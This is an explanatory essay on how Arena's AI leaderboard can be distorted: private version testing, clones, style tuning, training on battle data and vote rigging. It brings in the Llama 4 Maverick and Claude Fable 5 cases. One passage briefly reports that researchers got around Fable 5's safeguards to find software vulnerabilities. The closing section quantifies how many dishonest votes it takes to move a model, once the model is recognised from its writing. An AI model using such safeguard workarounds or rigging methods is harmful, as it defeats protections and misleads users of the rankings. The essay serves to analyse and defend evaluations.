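### What could judge open-ended answers?

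We can measure chess players against engines because the rules decide who wins, and the engines have proved their strength by winning. Some of an AI model's answers can be checked in a similar way, by running a program against tests or comparing a calculation with the right answer. But no such test exists for a condolence letter or a plan for a difficult conversation, and people bring many requests of this kind to a chat site.

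Another language model could mark old and new models' answers to the same questions, as a chess engine marks games from different decades. However, its verdicts would depend heavily on its instructions. On 17 November 2026, Arena changed how language models do the judging for its Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions by agents. It began using models from several companies as judges, had them review whole sessions and gave them clearer rules. The failure rates of most models being judged went up, although those models hadn't changed, and their order stayed broadly the same. A judge with fixed instructions would avoid such jumps, but it might favour answers that resemble its own. It may also be no better than the models it marks, whereas chess engines are stronger than any grandmaster.

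Unlike the grandmasters of 1972, an old AI model can return at its original strength, because anyone who has kept the files of an open-weight model can run it again unchanged. Arena could therefore enter a few old models in new battles each year and check whether their results against one another had changed. Suppose one model beat another in 60% of battles in 2023 but in only 50% of 1,000 new battles today. The drop would be well outside the margin of error, about 3 percentage points, and a 70-point rating gap would have disappeared. Since neither model had changed, the difference would have to come from the questions or the voters.

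Such a test would measure drift in the voting, but not whether voters' taste is better now than in 2023. It would also depend mostly on open-weight models, because a provider can permanently shut down a proprietary model.

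## What does a company gain by entering many versions of a model?

A chess player's bad tournaments count towards their rating as much as the good ones. If players could enter fifty tournaments under false names and keep only the best result, their ratings would rise without any improvement in their play. AI companies can do something similar on Arena by privately testing several versions of a model and releasing whichever they choose. The resulting gain is false to the extent that the versions' scores differ through luck rather than quality.

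### The best of many equal entries

A score's standard error is the typical size of its chance error. Between two equally good models, each vote is like a coin toss, so after n votes a model's share of wins will typically be off by 0.5/√n. Near an even match, one percentage point in that share is worth about 7 points on the leaderboard. The standard error of a score is therefore about

347 / √n

points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. As a check, the leader in mid-November 2026 had 4,273 votes, which gives a standard error of 5.3 and a 95% margin of about 10 points, the same as Arena published.

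Suppose a company enters 50 identical copies of a model whose true strength is 1500, and each copy collects 3,000 votes. The scores will scatter around 1500, and the company keeps the highest. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a formula for how high such a winner should be. Measured in standard errors, the expected highest of N scores is

N × ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

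where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a single score falls below x. The formula averages over all the ways in which one score can land at x while the other N − 1 land below it. For 50 copies the answer is 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points.

| Identical entries | Standard errors above true strength | Points, with 1,000 votes each | Points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
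| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few copies. Fewer votes per copy make it larger, and Arena's minimum is 1,000.

The published confidence interval doesn't account for picking the best of many entries, because it is calculated as if each score were the only one. With a single entry, the whole 95% interval should lie above the model's true strength only 2.5% of the time, but with 50 identical entries, the interval for the highest-scoring one does so 72% of the time.

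### Private tests before Llama 4

Arena's public tables don't show how many versions a company tried, so Singh and colleagues looked for them in the battles. From January to March 2025 they ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in total, and asked the models who they were. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, and the script voted only for ties, so the search should have had little effect on the rankings. Many unreleased models appeared under code names, but their replies included the name of their maker. Singh and colleagues traced 64 of these models to ten providers and could not identify the provider of another 14.

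On the main leaderboard they found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, had 16 more versions on the leaderboard for questions about images. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Arena's own experimental routers, which pass each question to another model, gave answers naming OpenAI or Google as their maker. Seven of the 27 Meta models were identified from only one to four answers each.

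Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and about 400 public models in the site's first two years. The researchers could not find out how Meta's 27 versions differed or how they scored.

Singh and colleagues suspect that parallel testing began earlier. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. They think it unlikely that one company could top the leaderboard twice in a week without testing several versions at once. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since Google could also have finished two versions a week apart.

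The paper accused Arena of having an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that larger companies submitted more because they developed more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two or three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

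In April 2024, Willison (2024) quoted part of that policy. The quoted passage allows companies to test unreleased models anonymously but doesn't mention testing several versions at once. Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly in future that this is allowed. The tests were therefore not secret, but a small provider could easily have missed that it was allowed to test 27 versions. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs, but they did not show that Arena had turned any away.

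### How many points the tests are worth

Singh and colleagues first estimated, using a simulation, that private testing could add about 100 points to a score. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation only drew random numbers around 1200 and took the highest, so the result depended on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the numbers. Arena ran its own simulation with identical entries and real voting data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

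The researchers then revised their simulation. It now generates battles, fits the Bradley–Terry model to them and shows a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 different versions. The revised paper's list of findings still has the old figure of about 100 points for ten versions. The researchers answered Arena's objection in an appendix that treats identical and different versions separately. For 50 identical versions, they get a gain of 17.7 points, using the approximation √(2 ln N), which gives 2.80 standard errors instead of 2.25.

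The estimates for identical entries are 11, 14 and 18 points, so the two sides barely disagree. Arena's estimate may be the lowest because real votes include ties, which make scores less noisy than they would be if every vote were a coin toss. Arena called the effect negligible. It is small next to 100 points, but 11 points would have covered more than half of the 18-point gap between first and twelfth place in early September 2026.

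Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the real leaderboard. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals, which overlapped. The revised paper includes these intervals, of about 21 points either way.

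With margins of error that wide, two identical models should differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. Arena was right that the result was ordinary noise, but the luckier copy still ranked five places higher.

The researchers also entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Equally good models would score this far apart only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version. The evidence is a little weaker than this suggests, because the researchers describe the two scores as the extremes of what they saw.

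### Separating luck from a better version

Most of the disagreement is about versions that really differ. Arena says in its note that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that only the gain from luck counts as bias. Singh and colleagues reply that companies normally test different versions, and that the gain from choosing among them remains no matter how many votes are cast.

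Both points are correct, and a short calculation shows how the gain divides. Suppose the versions' true strengths vary with a standard deviation of t points and each score has a standard error of e points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(t² + e²). With 50 versions, the winner should score 2.25 times this much above the average version. A fraction t² / (t² + e²) of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. With 3,000 votes for each version, the results are:

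| Standard deviation of true strengths | Winner's expected lead over the average version | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (identical) | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 points | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 points | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

The last row uses the example spread from Singh and colleagues' appendix. Luck matters least there, because a mediocre version would need a very large error to overtake the best one. A company with such varied versions can gain a lot from private testing, but nearly all of that gain would remain after new votes. The released model's score would be about right, at least as a measure of what Arena's voters prefer.

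This does not answer the complaint about fairness. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues compared a weaker family of models, whose owner could test several versions privately, with a stronger family whose owner submitted only one. The weaker family finished higher. Its winning version may have deserved that place, but the other company could probably have found an even better one if it had also tested several. A company can test versions with its own raters instead, but Arena lets it test them on the same public that will later decide the ranking.

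After Arena's reply, Singh, Nan and colleagues still gave private testing and the "handpicking" of scores as their first finding when they presented the work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In the conference abstract, though, they attribute the 27 versions to "one provider" and no longer name Meta.

### What a preliminary score corrects

Before the dispute, Arena published a tested model's score once the model had received 2,000 votes, including those cast during testing. The score on release day could therefore be based entirely on the votes the company had used to choose that version. If a company had tested 27 identical versions, the highest-scoring one would have started about 16 points too high by chance.

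New votes dilute this error because they come in after the choice. If Arena pools them with the old ones, 2,000 new votes reduce an error of 16 points to 8, and 18,000 reduce it to less than 2.

Arena first planned to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A company with exactly ten would have avoided the label, even though the highest-scoring of ten identical versions would start about 12 points too high. Under the policy that Arena published in April 2026, every privately tested model starts with a preliminary score, however many versions the company tested. A company also can't stop the test of a model that is already public, and Arena will publish that model's score whatever it is.

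Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version of the policy that also covers agents, contains the same rules. Neither version specifies how many new votes a score needs before it stops being preliminary, or sets a fixed limit on how many model versions a company may test.

The rule works well against luck in the long run, because votes that the company could not select gradually correct an inflated score. It does less on release day, when the score attracts the most attention. The label warns careful readers, but the score beside it is still too high. Arena could remove the error at once by discarding the test votes and starting again, much as it did with Claude Fable 5's older votes on four leaderboards, but this would delay the scores of newly released models.

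Readers also can't see how many versions a company tried or how the rejected ones did. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every tested version's score and limiting each company to a fixed number of tests, for example three at a time. With three identical versions and 3,000 votes each, luck would raise the winner's score by only about 5 points. But a limit would also slow down companies that use the tests honestly to compare different versions, whereas publishing the scores would let readers estimate how much luck raised the winner's score.

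### Clones entered in public

A company can also gain from luck without hiding any results, by releasing several nearly identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. Each clone gives the company another chance at a lucky score. Hays and colleagues, who studied this case, call this the "lottery ticket" effect.

A clone also has a side effect. It battles every other model, including the original, and these extra results shift all the fitted scores slightly. The shift may help or hurt the company. The paper's main theorem says that the extra chance outweighs this side effect, so that one more copy pays, under these conditions:

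- The model has a real chance of coming first on a leaderboard that matters to the company.
- There is also a real chance that none of the company's models will come first there.
- The leaderboard has enough models, and enough votes for each pair of them.

Cloning a model helps a company only if the model has a chance of winning and the company isn't already certain to win. The theorem requires many votes because its proof needs them to keep the side effect small. But votes also reduce luck, so if they keep accumulating and the models really differ, the winner eventually becomes certain. The first two conditions then can't both hold, and the company no longer has a reason to clone.

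The theorem assumes that voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes, so the problem doesn't come from careless or dishonest voting. Hays and colleagues illustrate it with n companies that each have one equally good model. Each company comes first with probability 1/n. If one of them enters k copies, counting the original, its chance becomes

k / (k + n − 1)

With ten companies, this chance rises from 10% to 18% if one company enters two copies, 36% if it enters five and 53% if it enters ten. If all ten companies entered ten copies each, each company's chance would return to 10%. The same number of votes would then be spread over 100 entries instead of ten, so every score would be noisier.

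The researchers simulated how much a model would gain from cloning on a realistic leaderboard. They treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and generated artificial votes, using each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair of models. They added one to five clones of one model at a time. With a single clone, some models rose seven or more places.

The largest gains came on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models on average. Models gained most where many others had similar scores, because a few lucky points moved them past several rivals. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes. They also mostly disappeared for the very best models, which had few places left to climb and whose scores were further apart. A clone is therefore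 more useful for moving up the middle of a specialised leaderboard than for taking first place on the main one.

These gains exist only in simulation. The closest real cases are openly declared variants, such as the "High" and "Max" settings of Claude Opus 5, which Arena lists separately. These are not clones, because customers can choose between the settings and the answers may differ in quality. Still, if voters like both settings about equally, the company has two chances of a lucky score. (Entering copies of other companies' models is a different method, which Fleisig and colleagues include under strategic nomination.)

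### Making companies rank their own models

Banning clones would require Arena to recognise them, which is difficult when a company keeps its model's files secret and can make tiny changes to each copy. Hays and colleagues propose a system called You-Rank-We-Rank that removes most of the benefit without identifying any clones. It has four steps:

1. Each company ranks its own models from best to worst.
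2. The leaderboard collects votes and fits the usual Bradley–Terry scores.
3. If a model scores higher than one that its company ranked above it, the system lowers its score to match. If several models above it have lower scores, it gets the lowest of them.
4. The leaderboard ranks all models by these corrected scores.

Suppose a company enters two identical copies, A and B, and ranks A first. By luck, one copy scores 1510 and the other 1490. If A is the lucky one, nothing changes and the company's best score is 1510. If B is the lucky one, the system lowers B to 1490, so the company's best score is 1490. Each outcome is equally likely:

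| Fitted scores | Company's best score now | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank | Best score if conflicting scores were averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1510, B 1490 | 1510 | 1510 | 1510 |
| A 1490, B 1510 | 1510 | 1490 | 1500 |
| Average | 1510 | 1500 | 1505 |

At present, a company that enters two copies of a model, A and B, always gets the higher of their two scores. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, its best score is always A's score, as if it had never entered B. To gain from entering both, the company would have to guess in advance which copy would be lucky, which it can't do.

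The last column shows why the system takes the lowest score. Researchers had earlier tested a related method at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Authors ranked their own papers, and the method averaged review scores that conflicted with that ranking. Averaging works well when the number of entries is fixed, but here a company can add entries, and averaging would let it keep half the benefit of its clone.

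Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, a company gains almost nothing by entering anything other than one copy of each model, whatever rankings the companies submit. Clones can still bring a small gain because they slightly affect other models' scores. The limit on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes halve it. In the simulations, the average gain from cloning fell to about zero, although a few models still rose by around two places.

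If companies rank their models correctly, the corrections also can't increase the largest error in any model's score.

However, a company that ranks its models in the wrong order can do lasting damage to their ratings. Suppose its models have true strengths of 1500 and 1460, and it mistakenly ranks the weaker one first. You-Rank-We-Rank will then rate the better model at about 1460, no matter how many votes are cast. When the researchers added random errors to the companies' rankings, You-Rank-We-Rank was still more accurate than the present system in most cases. It lost its advantage only when the number of wrongly ordered pairs was about as large as the number of models.

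A company may also misrank its models on purpose. For example, it might have a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model. Neither can come first in the overall table, but the open-weight model could come first among open-weight models. If the company truthfully ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model will pull the open-weight model down too. Ranking the open-weight model first avoids this risk.

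Hays and colleagues offer a remedy for each problem. For mistakes, the system could apply a company's ranking only where the models' confidence intervals overlap, so that enough votes would eventually override it. Private testing would also help prevent mistakes, because a company could learn which of its models is better, provided that the public score used only new votes. To discourage deliberate misranking, the system could make its corrections separately within each leaderboard, so that the closed model's score would not affect the open-weight table. But two models might then appear in opposite orders on different tables, which could confuse readers.

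The hardest problem is timing, because the proofs assume that all models enter at once, while companies release new ones throughout the year. A company could enter a model, wait for its score, and then enter a clone and rank it above the original. The system would not lower the clone's score, because the company has no model ranked above it. The company could repeat this until one copy got lucky, which would again give it the best of many tries. Requiring new models to rank below older ones would stop this, but it would also hold back every successor that really was better. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

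## Can a model win votes without being the better model?

The rules of chess determine who wins, regardless of which player people prefer, whereas Arena lets voters choose the winner. A company can therefore train its model to give the kind of answer voters like. The model may then rise in the rankings without becoming more accurate or useful, even if every vote is honest.

Judged sports are a closer comparison than chess. Until 2018, figure skaters earned 10% more for a jump in the second half of a programme, because jumping on tired legs is harder. At that year's Winter Olympics, the Russian skater Alina Zagitova put all seven jumping passes of her free skate in the second half and won the gold medal by 1.31 points. Some critics found the programme lopsided, but she had broken no rule and landed the jumps. From the next season, the International Skating Union gave the bonus only for the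 last three jumping passes of a free skate. Unlike skating judges, Arena's voters have no published scoring system, so a company has to work out what they reward from past votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model in second place was a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. According to the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), Meta's materials described it as an "experimental chat version" "optimized for conversationality". Many users still assumed it was the model they could download.

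Users soon noticed that the released Llama 4 model didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen from the experimental version in battles. Arena published more than 2,000 battles so that people could compare the two versions. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more engaging. When Arena added the released model to the leaderboard a few days later, it ranked 32nd.

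Arena said in a statement on 8 April (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. Arena also said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and promised to revise its rules. Meta replied that the version was a chat experiment and that it had never hidden this. Its executives denied training on test data, and its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said the public versions needed time to stabilise.

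As in account boosting, one competitor earned the rating and another got the credit for it.

The drop from 2nd to 32nd place is probably an upper limit on the effect of tuning for votes in this case. The experimental version may also have been better in ways unrelated to style, and if Al-Dahle was right, early faults may have lowered the released version's rank.

### What voters reward

LMSYS (2024), which then ran Arena, measured how an answer's length and its number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text affected its chance of winning. Length had by far the largest effect. If two models were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about a 56% chance of winning. That is equivalent to a 43-point rating lead, which is more than the gap between first and twelfth place in November 2026, although voters' tastes may have changed since 2024.

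In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report that both human and AI judges strongly favour lists, links, bold text and emojis, and that models can exploit this to rank higher on Arena. In a personal blog, ascl1u analysed 140,000 Arena battles and found that formatting helped to predict the winner when the models were evenly matched. This makes sense, because a voter who sees two good answers has to choose on some other basis.

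Style would be a bigger worry if it made up for mistakes. Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. When they asked for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy and language, AI judges became much better at assessing accuracy, but crowd workers didn't improve significantly. The workers had probably missed many of the errors, and being asked about accuracy doesn't help people spot errors if they don't know the right answer.

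### How Arena corrects for style

LMSYS's remedy, style control, adds the features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry fit. In its simplest form, with length as the only feature, the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γz))

Here z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, which gives 0.2 for answers of 600 and 400 words. It then rescales the results so that their standard deviation is 1. γ measures how much length influences the votes, and LMSYS estimates γ and the models' strengths together from those votes. Each further feature adds another term of the same kind.

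The method works because a model doesn't always write the longer answer. If models win more often when their answer is longer, the fit attributes the extra wins to length.

For example, suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are usually longer by one standard deviation. Using the 2024 estimate of length's effect, 43 of those points come from the extra words. The corrected lead is 27 points, so A should win about 54% of battles when the answers are equally long.

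However, a correlation between length and votes doesn't prove that voters like length for its own sake. A longer answer may win because it covers something the shorter one left out, and style control then removes points the model deserved. Arena later extended style control to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds, and acknowledged the same difficulty, since positive answers may also tend to be better.

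Style control also can't correct for features it doesn't measure. When Arena controlled for the original four, the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth. Those four didn't include emojis or a cheerful tone, and a company can always look for another quality that voters like and Arena hasn't measured, such as sounding confident.

The size of the effect also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web. It went back to showing its search rankings without the style correction by default while it studied why.

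### How often are the voters wrong?

Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer had correctly explained that the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another example, voters preferred an answer that put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

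Surge competes with Arena by selling evaluations done by people it recruits, and it does not explain how it chose the 500 votes or who judged them.

The 52% figure is also hard to believe as a measure of all votes. Two people who choose between two answers by tossing a coin will disagree half the time, so 52% disagreement would mean that Arena's votes predict which answer Surge would prefer no better than chance. Yet votes separate strong models from weak ones quite reliably. The leader in November 2026, for example, had an expected score of 78% against a small IBM model. Surge may have looked mainly at close battles or counted tie votes as disagreements. Its examples show that voters sometimes reward a plain error, but they don't show how often this happens.

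Arena itself has produced better evidence. On 14 July 2026 it introduced an optional ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. For a random sample of battles, software extracts each claim that can be checked on the web, and AI search agents estimate the probability that it is true. The model whose claims are more accurate on average wins the comparison, and a larger margin counts for more. Arena then fits one set of scores to both the votes and these results, giving accuracy a 25% weight.

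The sample included about 130,000 text battles. Answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers. Most of the models voters liked best lost points as accuracy received more weight. Models from OpenAI and SpaceXAI tended to rise or hold steady, while those from Anthropic and Google tended to fall or hold steady. Two models from Meta and Baidu fell heavily.

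Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's score from votes and its score for accuracy, and called the two "largely orthogonal". A high score from votes is therefore poor evidence that a model gets its facts right. This doesn't mean that voters prefer false answers, because a model can also avoid false claims by saying very little, which voters usually penalise and the accuracy score never does.

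### Training on Arena's own data

A company can use data from the battles to learn what voters like. Arena gives providers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. It also publishes some of its data.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data from Arena's battles, OpenAI received 20.4%, and the 83 open-weight models they counted received a combined 29.7%. A company gets more data when it enters more models, including private variants, and when Arena shows those models more often.

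To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained versions of one small model on mixtures with different shares of it. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from Arena, using an AI judge to compare each answer with another model's. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, while the version trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve, which suggests that the model had mainly become better at the kind of task found on Arena.

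Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result isn't evidence about scores on its leaderboard. The objection is fair about the size of the gain. An AI judge's preferences differ from those of human voters, and a gain against one opponent on 500 hard questions can't be converted into leaderboard points. But the questions came from Arena's users, and it would be surprising if training on those users' questions didn't help a model win their votes at all.

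The experiment also can't show whether a model learns from this data what people ask about and how to help them, which would make it a better product, or only which kinds of answer win.

### Why a company keeps tuning

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a benchmark as a game between companies. Each company has a model whose quality the organiser can't observe, and can pay for extra training that raises only the model's score on that benchmark. The company's reward depends on its rank. They prove that under the usual rules there is generally no Nash equilibrium, where no company could do better by changing its own plan alone.

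An invented example with two companies, A and B, shows why. A's model deserves 50 points and B's deserves 48. First place is worth 10 to either company, and each extra point costs 1. If neither tunes its model, B can pay for 3 points, take first place and gain 7 overall. A can then pay for 2 points to retake the lead, and the two keep overtaking each other. Once A reaches 58 points, B would have to pay 11 to pass it, more than first place is worth, so B stops tuning. A would now lead without tuning, so it stops too, and B can start again.

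The proposed solution is "tune-before-test", in which the organiser gives every model the same small amount of training for the task before testing. Further training brings less and less improvement, so a company would need far more of it to gain an advantage. In the case study, the organiser trained each model for 3,000 steps, and a company would then have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. Under the conditions of the theorem, no company tunes for the benchmark and the models rank by quality.

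Chen and colleagues wrote about benchmarks in general, and their solution would be hard to apply to Arena. Providers would have to let Arena train their closed models, and the training would make every model more pleasing to voters. Arena would then rank models that customers can't get.

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model companies that divide their investment among abilities such as mathematics and coding to raise their share of wins. They find that a stable outcome exists if the returns on investment diminish fast enough. This is more reassuring than Chen and colleagues' conclusion, partly because a share of wins changes gradually, while a rank can change with a tiny difference in score. Headlines about Arena report ranks, so Chen and colleagues' assumption that companies compete for rank seems closer to what companies care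 about near the top.

Raman and colleagues also looked at data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Companies improved more in the categories where they were behind, and the top of the table became more crowded. But each company kept its own strengths, and customers spread their use over more companies, so competition has not yet made all the models alike. Raman and colleagues assume in their theory that investment improves real ability, so the theory can't be used to work out how much of the improvement came from learning to please voters.

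### The case for pleasing users

People use chat models to get answers they can understand, and a clear layout and friendly tone can help. Arena argues that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because communicating well is part of a chat model's job. It is more worried that an attractive answer will hide errors. Arena also argued, in its reply to Singh and colleagues, that a company can gain a lot of points only by substantially improving its model.

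This is clearly right for some requests. If someone asks for a birthday poem and prefers one of two, no hidden fact could show that the choice was wrong. In the cake pan example, a voter who measured the pans would presumably want to change their vote. So a model that wins by pleasing voters is the better model when they can judge the result for themselves, but it may not be when they need to check something and don't.

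On this view, Meta did nothing wrong by building a model that people enjoyed talking to. If Meta had released that version, the model's second-place ranking would have accurately shown what Arena's voters preferred.

### Tying a score to a product

Arena leaves taste to the voters, but its rules are meant to ensure that the public can use the model that earned the score. Under the current policy, a model qualifies if people anywhere can download it, access it through a public API or use it in a public service.

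A company can also get a preliminary score for a model it is about to release. It must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, make the model available in Arena's direct chat, publicly promise a general release within two weeks of the score, and keep the model accessible to Arena for at least 30 days. If the versions differ, or the company misses the deadline or withdraws access early, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can evaluate it again. These rules would have excluded the experimental Maverick, because Meta released a different model from the one that was scored.

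The 30-day minimum also applies to models that are already public. It stops a company from offering an expensive version just long enough to collect votes, but it guarantees customers access to that version for only a month.

A company can change a model's behavior without retraining it by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. The company could use it to request longer answers and more emojis. The policy of 30 April 2026 let providers choose a system prompt when Arena added their public models. The current version no longer includes that permission but doesn't forbid the practice.

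### The restart of Claude Fable 5's scores

Even an honest provider may have to change a model after release. Arena discarded Claude Fable 5's votes from before 1 July 2026 on its leaderboards for coding, images, documents and web search. It gave no reason, but the date matches a change Anthropic had made to the product.

Anthropic released the model on 9 June and suspended it three days later, when the US government put it under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around its safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique, and the model returned on 1 July. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

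Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returned model solved 54.8% of software tasks on the first attempt, about 10 percentage points lower than in June, while its results on professional office tasks hardly changed. Mercor, which runs the benchmark, still ranked it first.

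The most likely reason for the restart is therefore that the June votes were for a somewhat different product. This does not explain why Arena restarted three tables where coding matters less but not the main text table, where people also ask about code.

A rule about identical models doesn't settle a case like this. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time, so a score that includes them may soon be out of date. Leaving them out would mean scoring a version that the public can't use. Restarting the count after a change is a sensible compromise, provided that Arena learns of the change.

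### Scores without voters

On 30 July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a score before people have voted on it. It relies on a reward model, an AI system that Arena trained on millions of votes to predict which answer a person would prefer. Arena describes four steps:

1. It takes real questions and answers from recent battles.
2. The new model answers the same questions.
3. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference between the two numbers becomes a probability that the new answer would win.
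4. Arena adds these predicted votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the score as usual.

Arena trained a reward model on data through April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its predicted ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, it picked the higher-rated one over 90% of the time. Arena considers models within 5 points too close to separate even with human votes, and some of the top models are closer than that.

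AutoEval creates a new target. A company that could get scores for many versions of a model, in under an hour each, could keep the version the reward model scored highest. Some of that version's lead would come from the reward model's mistakes. Adding more predicted votes wouldn't help, because the reward model repeats the same mistakes, whereas luck in human votes averages out as more people vote. The high correlation doesn't rule this out, because Arena measured it on models that nobody is known to have tuned against AutoEval. Arena itself suggests using AutoEval to pick the most promising models from a large pool before a full test.

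Arena labels the scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted, so this kind of error should be temporary. A model that has learned to score well with the reward model by doing what voters like will keep its points. Companies that hold a lot of Arena's data could already train a similar reward model, and AutoEval would mainly give the same method to those that don't.

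## How many dishonest votes does it take to move a model?

Vote rigging on Arena means voting for a model to raise its rank, regardless of the quality of its answers. In simulations, a few hundred to a few thousand dishonest votes moved a model one to four places. Casting those votes could require entering tens of thousands of battles, because Arena picks the models and hides their names until after the vote. Win traders have a similar problem when a game chooses their opponents.

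### Recognising a model by its answers

Anonymity is the main protection against vote rigging. If voters can't tell which model wrote which answer, a vote meant for their favourite is just as likely to go to a rival. Arena also discards votes from battles in which an answer reveals the model's name.

But models have recognisable writing habits. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested 22 models from Arena and found that a simple program could identify most of them with more than 95% accuracy. Several of the researchers had helped to create Chatbot Arena.

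The figure comes from test sets in which the target model wrote half the answers. In real battles its share would be far smaller, so a larger share of the flagged answers would be mistakes. Suppose the target is one of 129 models, all equally likely to appear, and the program wrongly flags 5% of the other models' answers. In 1,000 battles, the target would write about 15 of the 2,000 answers. The program would find nearly all of these, but it would also flag about 100 answers by other models. The mistaken votes would be spread across many models and mostly cancel out, but they would give Arena more odd votes to notice.

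Other researchers had mixed success at identifying models from their answers. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained a program to tell 25 models apart. On the real site, it correctly identified the model behind 328 of 360 answers, which came from three of the 25. Fleisig and colleagues used cruder methods. On the answers it was most confident about, their program was right more than 80% of the time for most open-weight models, but only about 40% to 50% of the time for proprietary ones, where guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

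Providers can recognise their own models more easily than outsiders can, and they also have the most to gain from a higher rank.

### What one vote is worth

Suppose a model has N votes and wins about half its battles. One extra win raises its share of wins by about 0.5/N, which adds about

347 / N

points to its score. A model with 5,000 votes would therefore need about 260 extra wins to gain 18 points, the gap between first and twelfth place in early September 2026. A model with 84,000 votes would need about 4,400.

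New models are the easiest to move because they have the fewest votes, but later honest votes shrink the gain. After 45,000 honest votes, the 260 dishonest ones would add less than 2 points.

Huang and colleagues estimated the number of votes more directly, using an offline copy of Arena with about 1.7 million real votes. They added votes from a simulated attacker who voted only after recognising the target, and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 battles. The attacker's program recognised the target with 95% accuracy.

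| Change in the target's rank | Dishonest votes | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 1st down to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The model in 129th place was easier to move partly because it had only 2,443 votes, while the one in fifth had 47,703.

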